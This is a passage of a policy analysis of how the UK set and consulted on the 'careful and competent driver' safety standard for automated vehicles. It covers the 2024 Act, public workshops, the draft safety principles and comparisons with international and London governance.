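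Transport for London (TfL) thought all three standards were too low. It reported that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were killed or seriously injured in London in 2019, compared with 575 car occupants. A standard that compares automated vehicles with the average driver uses that pattern as its baseline.

The commissions worried that if automated vehicles only had to match average driving, they could meet the standard while occasionally crashing the way drunk drivers do. Courts imprison people for such crashes, but a regulator would have to accept them as part of the system. This is a strong objection, although a car that causes fewer crashes overall would still spare some people from injury.

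The commissions called the choice of standard "essentially a political question, best taken by ministers", because the remaining risk has to be acceptable to the public. They recommended that the government publish a standard for regulators to measure the cars against, including a comparison with the harm human drivers cause in Great Britain. Many respondents demanded that no group of road users face more risk than it does now, and the commissions expected the standard to reflect this.

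### From a proposal to an Act of Parliament

Later in 2022 ministers proposed the "competent and careful" standard and invited comments. According to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024), officials judged 37 of the 66 usable responses (56%) to be in favour, 26 (39%) against and three (5%) neutral.

The figure of 56% is weak evidence of public support, because few people replied and individuals were less supportive than organisations. Among organisations, 73% were in favour, which implies that only about a third of individuals were. Some opponents understood the standard to be weaker than the government intended, others wanted a higher one, and none thought it too strict. Ministers kept the standard anyway, arguing that a higher one could delay the technology and sacrifice safety improvements, and that the public would not accept a lower one. They left open the possibility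 of raising it as the technology improves.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 made this level the legal minimum. It requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles, which the government will use to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement, and the government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until they do.

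The Act sets a minimum standard, so ministers could have chosen a higher one without changing the law. It also does not define how a careful and competent driver behaves. The government therefore issued a call for evidence in June 2025 on how to describe the standard, how to measure it and whether to include a principle on fairness. It received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations.

### What 84 people made of the standard

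The government had also consulted the public. It held public dialogues on automated vehicles in 2018, and a later project, the Great Self-Driving Exploration, let people experience the technology as well as discuss it. For the safety principles, it commissioned six workshops on the careful and competent standard. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), by the consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility, describes the workshops.

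The workshops took place in Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk, where the researchers recruited people in and around the village of Acle. Each place had one workshop for drivers and another for non-drivers. In total, 45 drivers and 39 non-drivers took part. Participants watched a video about automated vehicles, questioned an expert, discussed casualty figures, and sorted examples of driving and kinds of evidence.

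Keeping drivers and non-drivers apart was a good decision, because they disagreed about how well people drive now. Most drivers thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but nobody in the Leicester non-drivers' workshop did. Participants there described frequent crashes and impatient drivers, though some wondered whether they just remembered bad driving better. The casualty figures mostly reinforced what people already believed. Those who trusted drivers thought the numbers were low for the amount of driving people do, while those who didn't thought they were high.

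People understood "careful and competent" to mean different standards of driving. One non-driver in Stirling wanted the benchmark to be at least as good as the top 5% of drivers, while others there thought the phrase described an average driver. A driver there said there were 15 different opinions in the room about what it meant.

Support for the benchmark still grew. Before the workshops, 38% of 87 survey respondents called it a reasonable way to judge the safety of automated vehicles. Afterwards, 73% of 84 did. The number who were unsure fell from 39 to 14, while the number who rejected the benchmark fell from 15 to nine, so most of the shift seems to have come from people who had been unsure. The published figures don't link each person's two answers, so it's unclear how many people changed their minds.

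Much of this support probably came from the explanation that participants received. Facilitators showed them a graph in which careful and competent driving was the "golden standard", well above the average. The researchers found that people accepted the benchmark only when it was clearly higher than average driving. The 73% who supported the
standard had therefore learned to think of it as high, so the result is weaker evidence of how people would judge the phrase on its own.

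Participants were much clearer about who should judge the cars. Nobody suggested that companies should set the standard, and many distrusted information directly from manufacturers. When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose real-world safety results. They also wanted videos of cars handling difficult situations, and continued monitoring after release. One driver in Leicester feared that companies would start with excellent cars to win customers and then let standards slip.

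The rural drivers in the workshops wanted an automated vehicle to cross road markings where a safe manoeuvre required it. The rural non-drivers wanted it to strictly follow the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules, but accepted breaking the law to avoid an accident. In the cyclist case, these views are close to the arguments for the Wide pass and for waiting, respectively. But the workshops were about a general benchmark, so nobody asked participants to compare the two manoeuvres or to say how much extra risk an occupant should accept to protect a cyclist.

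Eighty-four people can't represent the country, so the researchers recommended testing the wording on a representative sample. *Safety first?*, a separate DG Cities survey on how safety levels affect people's willingness to use the cars, found that many respondents did not treat safety as a priority. But it also found that raising safety above the careful and competent level could significantly increase support. This fits the workshops, where people became more supportive of the benchmark as they came to see it as demanding. It also weakens the argument that a higher standard must delay the benefits, because a slower launch could still save more lives if many more people then used the cars.

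### The ten draft principles

On 17 June 2026, the UK government published a draft statement of safety principles for automated vehicles and invited anyone to comment. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The Department for Transport's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets a safety standard equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers and describes it through ten principles.

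Five of these cover basic driving: a car should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, respond to hazards early, adapt to the road and weather, and behave predictably. The sixth is that it should improve road safety for everyone. The seventh and eighth cover safe behaviour around other road users, especially vulnerable ones, and around emergency services. The last two require a car to drive itself only within the limits of its design and to suit the territory where it operates.

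The first principle largely decides the cyclist example. Under the Highway Code, drivers should leave at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist at up to 30 mph, which rules out a closer pass. Drivers may also cross a solid centre line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less, if the road is clear. If the cyclist is that slow, the car may therefore Wait or make the Wide pass.

The other principles don't determine whether the car should choose Wait or the Wide pass. Under the sixth, the car should minimise risk to its occupants and other road users. This favours Wait if it means total risk, since Wait causes 6 injuries and the Wide pass 7, but the Wide pass if it means the risk to whoever is most exposed. The seventh, which gives special weight to cyclists, also favours the Wide pass, because it cuts cyclist injuries from 2 to 1. A careful and competent driver might do either. The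 draft therefore rules out the manoeuvre with the lowest total harm and leaves the carmaker to choose between the other two.

### What people's input changed

The government has explained its response to most of the main requests.

| Request | Who made it | Result in the 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Protect each group of road users | Road-user groups, and most respondents in 2025 | Partly adopted |
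| Describe the standard through driving behaviour | Workshop participants and many respondents in 2025 | Adopted |
| Set a standard above careful and competent | Some respondents in 2022 and 2025, and some workshop participants | Rejected |
| Set a numerical safety target | A respondent in 2025 and a workshop participant | Rejected |
| Require cars' decisions to be explainable | Some respondents in 2025 | Left to other regulations |

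Consultation has had its clearest success on fairness between groups. In a summary of the 2025 responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport reports that 85% of the 59 people and organisations who answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness. The government had already proposed this principle, but cyclists, motorcyclists and horse riders had been pressing the Law Commissions on the same point for years. Under the current sixth draft principle, cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

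The word "disproportionate" makes the British draft principle weaker than many of those groups wanted. Suppose human drivers in a city seriously injure 60 car occupants, 20 cyclists and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated vehicles would injure 30 occupants, 22 cyclists and 20 pedestrians. Total injuries would fall from 100 to 72, but injuries to cyclists would rise by 10%. That result would fail the European experts' test, under which no category of road user may face more danger than before. Under the British draft, a carmaker could argue that two extra injured cyclists are not disproportionate when 30 fewer occupants are hurt. The consultation paper says that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group, and the principle would be better if it said the same.

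Ministers refused a higher standard because, they said, nobody had defined one that regulators could measure, and many of the behaviours respondents associated with it also appeared in their descriptions of careful and competent driving. They added that a higher standard might impose requirements beyond the international rules and delay the introduction of automated vehicles. The risk of delay deserves weight, but the objection about definition is less convincing, because the government also admits that the responses gave no clear definition of careful and competent driving. It solved that problem by listing behaviours, and it could have described a higher standard in the same way, for example by requiring earlier detection of hazards.

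Under the tenth principle, comparisons with human drivers should use British drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules. This choice can make a large difference. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious-injury crashes per billion miles, and that drunk, distracted or rule-breaking drivers cover a tenth of the miles but have 40 of the crashes. The remaining drivers have 60 crashes in 900 million miles, or about 67 per billion. On these invented figures, a car that matched the remaining drivers would have a third fewer serious-injury crashes per mile than the average human driver.

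That would be a real improvement, but still far from the "very best drivers", whom the workshop researchers said the standard should represent. The consultation paper also cites research by Waymo finding that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. A car that achieved this on British roads would have 15 crashes per billion miles in the example, so another company's car could have more than four times as many and still meet the standard. Although one company's American results can't show what every developer could achieve in Britain, they suggest that ministers should plan to raise the standard once British data exist.

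The government has better reasons for refusing to set a number. Severe crashes are so rare that small trials can't show whether a car meets a target. The Law Commissions had also recognised this, citing a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that automated vehicles would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that they had 20% fewer fatalities than the average American driver. The government adds that crash rates vary between types of road, that some police forces' records are unreliable, and that results would arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a new car.

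These are good reasons not to demand proof before authorisation, but weaker reasons to have no target for later years, when large fleets will have driven much further. The Act already requires the transport secretary to publish an annual assessment of the cars' performance, and that report could compare each group's injury rate with a published figure. Numerical measures could also cover behaviour, such as how often a car leaves a cyclist less than 1.5 metres of space. The *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) by ITS UK, a transport technology trade body, supports the draft but likewise asks for clear definitions and objective metrics.

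As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published its response to the consultation. Transport minister Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that it would be asked to approve the final principles in 2027, subject to the consultation's outcome. The rest of the regulatory framework should follow in the second half of that year.

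### Decisions with less public input

While Britain was consulting on its principles, governments were finishing international rules for automated driving at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which sets vehicle standards for many countries. They adopted the rules in June 2026. The draft rules required cars to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The draft also required manufacturers to run a safety management system, support their safety claims with evidence and report on how the cars performed in use.

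Common rules let a manufacturer prepare one set of evidence for many countries, and they give small countries the benefit of expertise they may not have. But mostly officials and specialists attend the negotiations, and a cyclist has no obvious way to take part. The rules also affect what national consultations can achieve. British ministers cited alignment with them as a reason not to go further, so the public was commenting on a standard that governments were settling elsewhere. The international text says "at least", so a country can aim higher, although manufacturers might then have to spend more time and money.

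The European Transport Safety Council has made a similar complaint about the European Union, where closed committees take important decisions on automated driving. Technical committees need some privacy to discuss companies' confidential data, but they could still publish the safety evidence, the options they considered and each country's vote. Without these, people affected by a decision can't tell whether their government supported it or why.

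In the United States, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, in response to mishaps. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* describes a broader plan to prioritise safety, cut red tape and encourage innovation. An American agency must normally publish a proposed rule, accept comments from anyone, and respond to the significant points before making the rule final. The public can therefore object formally, but usually only after officials have framed the problem and drafted an answer.

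London has a different dispute, over which level of government should decide. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that national government grants permits for automated passenger services but needs consent from Transport for London (TfL) to issue one for London. The Assembly's transport committee wants ministers to let TfL, which already licenses taxis and private hire cars, issue the permits itself. According to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026), the committee also wants TfL to be able to withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes.

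The committee has a reasonable case. It heard that hesitant cars and unexpected manoeuvres could cause congestion and danger, and it was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's complicated streets. A local authority knows those streets and answers to the people who use them. But control over permits is an imprecise way to influence a vehicle's objective. A cap on fleet size would reduce how often cyclists meet automated vehicles, but it wouldn't change how the vehicles pass them. To influence that, TfL would have to make particular driving behaviour a condition of its consent, and it had not yet published its criteria when the committee reported.

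The dispute has had little effect on the roads so far. Britain opened the permit route in May 2026, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported in September that the first service did not use it. The developer Wayve runs the cars with Uber under private hire licences, so they must carry a human driver. This was still the case at the start of November, so TfL has some time to consult Londoners before it has to decide on a driverless service.

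### Whether the British process passes the tests

The British process does well on some of the five tests of a legitimate decision and poorly on others.

Its record on standing, meaning whose views are included, is mixed. The Act requires ministers to consult organisations that represent businesses, road users and road safety, but not the general public. Of the 65 organisations that answered the 2025 call for evidence, 11 were safety and road-user groups and 27 were insurers, trade bodies, vehicle operators, developers or manufacturers. No disability group replied, though other respondents warned that sensors might fail to recognise a wheelchair user or someone with a guide dog. The workshops partly made up for this, since nearly half the participants were non-drivers, and the 2026 consultation was open to everyone.

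The workshop participants were also well informed about the technology and about road casualties in general, but not about trade-offs. Nobody showed them a choice like the one between Wait and the Wide pass, with the risk to each person, and the consultation paper doesn't contain one either. The paper asks whether the principles give "sufficient protection for all road users", which nearly everyone can interpret in their own favour. Two people may both answer yes while one pictures a car that waits and the other pictures a car that overtakes.

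Britain does best at publishing its reasons. Anyone can read and judge why the government rejected a higher standard and a numerical target. But the draft omits a principle on explainability, leaving other regulations to ensure that people can find out why a particular car acted as it did. Some respondents thought the omission would weaken ethical oversight and make unfair treatment harder to detect.

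The fairness principle and the focus on behaviour show that people's views could affect the draft, at least when ministers were already sympathetic. The level of the standard was less open to influence. The government proposed it in 2022, Parliament made it the legal minimum in 2024, and ministers have defended it against calls for a higher one in every consultation since. The 2026 consultation still asked whether people agreed with it. The government would help to show that the question was sincere if its response explained what would have changed its mind.

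The rules on revision favour speed over scrutiny. Parliament must vote for the first statement, but a later version takes effect after 40 days unless either House votes against it. Ministers must consult again before each change, but they could raise the standard quickly if British data showed that the cars could do better. They could also weaken the protection for cyclists without Parliament voting for the change, although the Act would still require them to aim for the safety of a careful and competent driver unless Parliament amended it.
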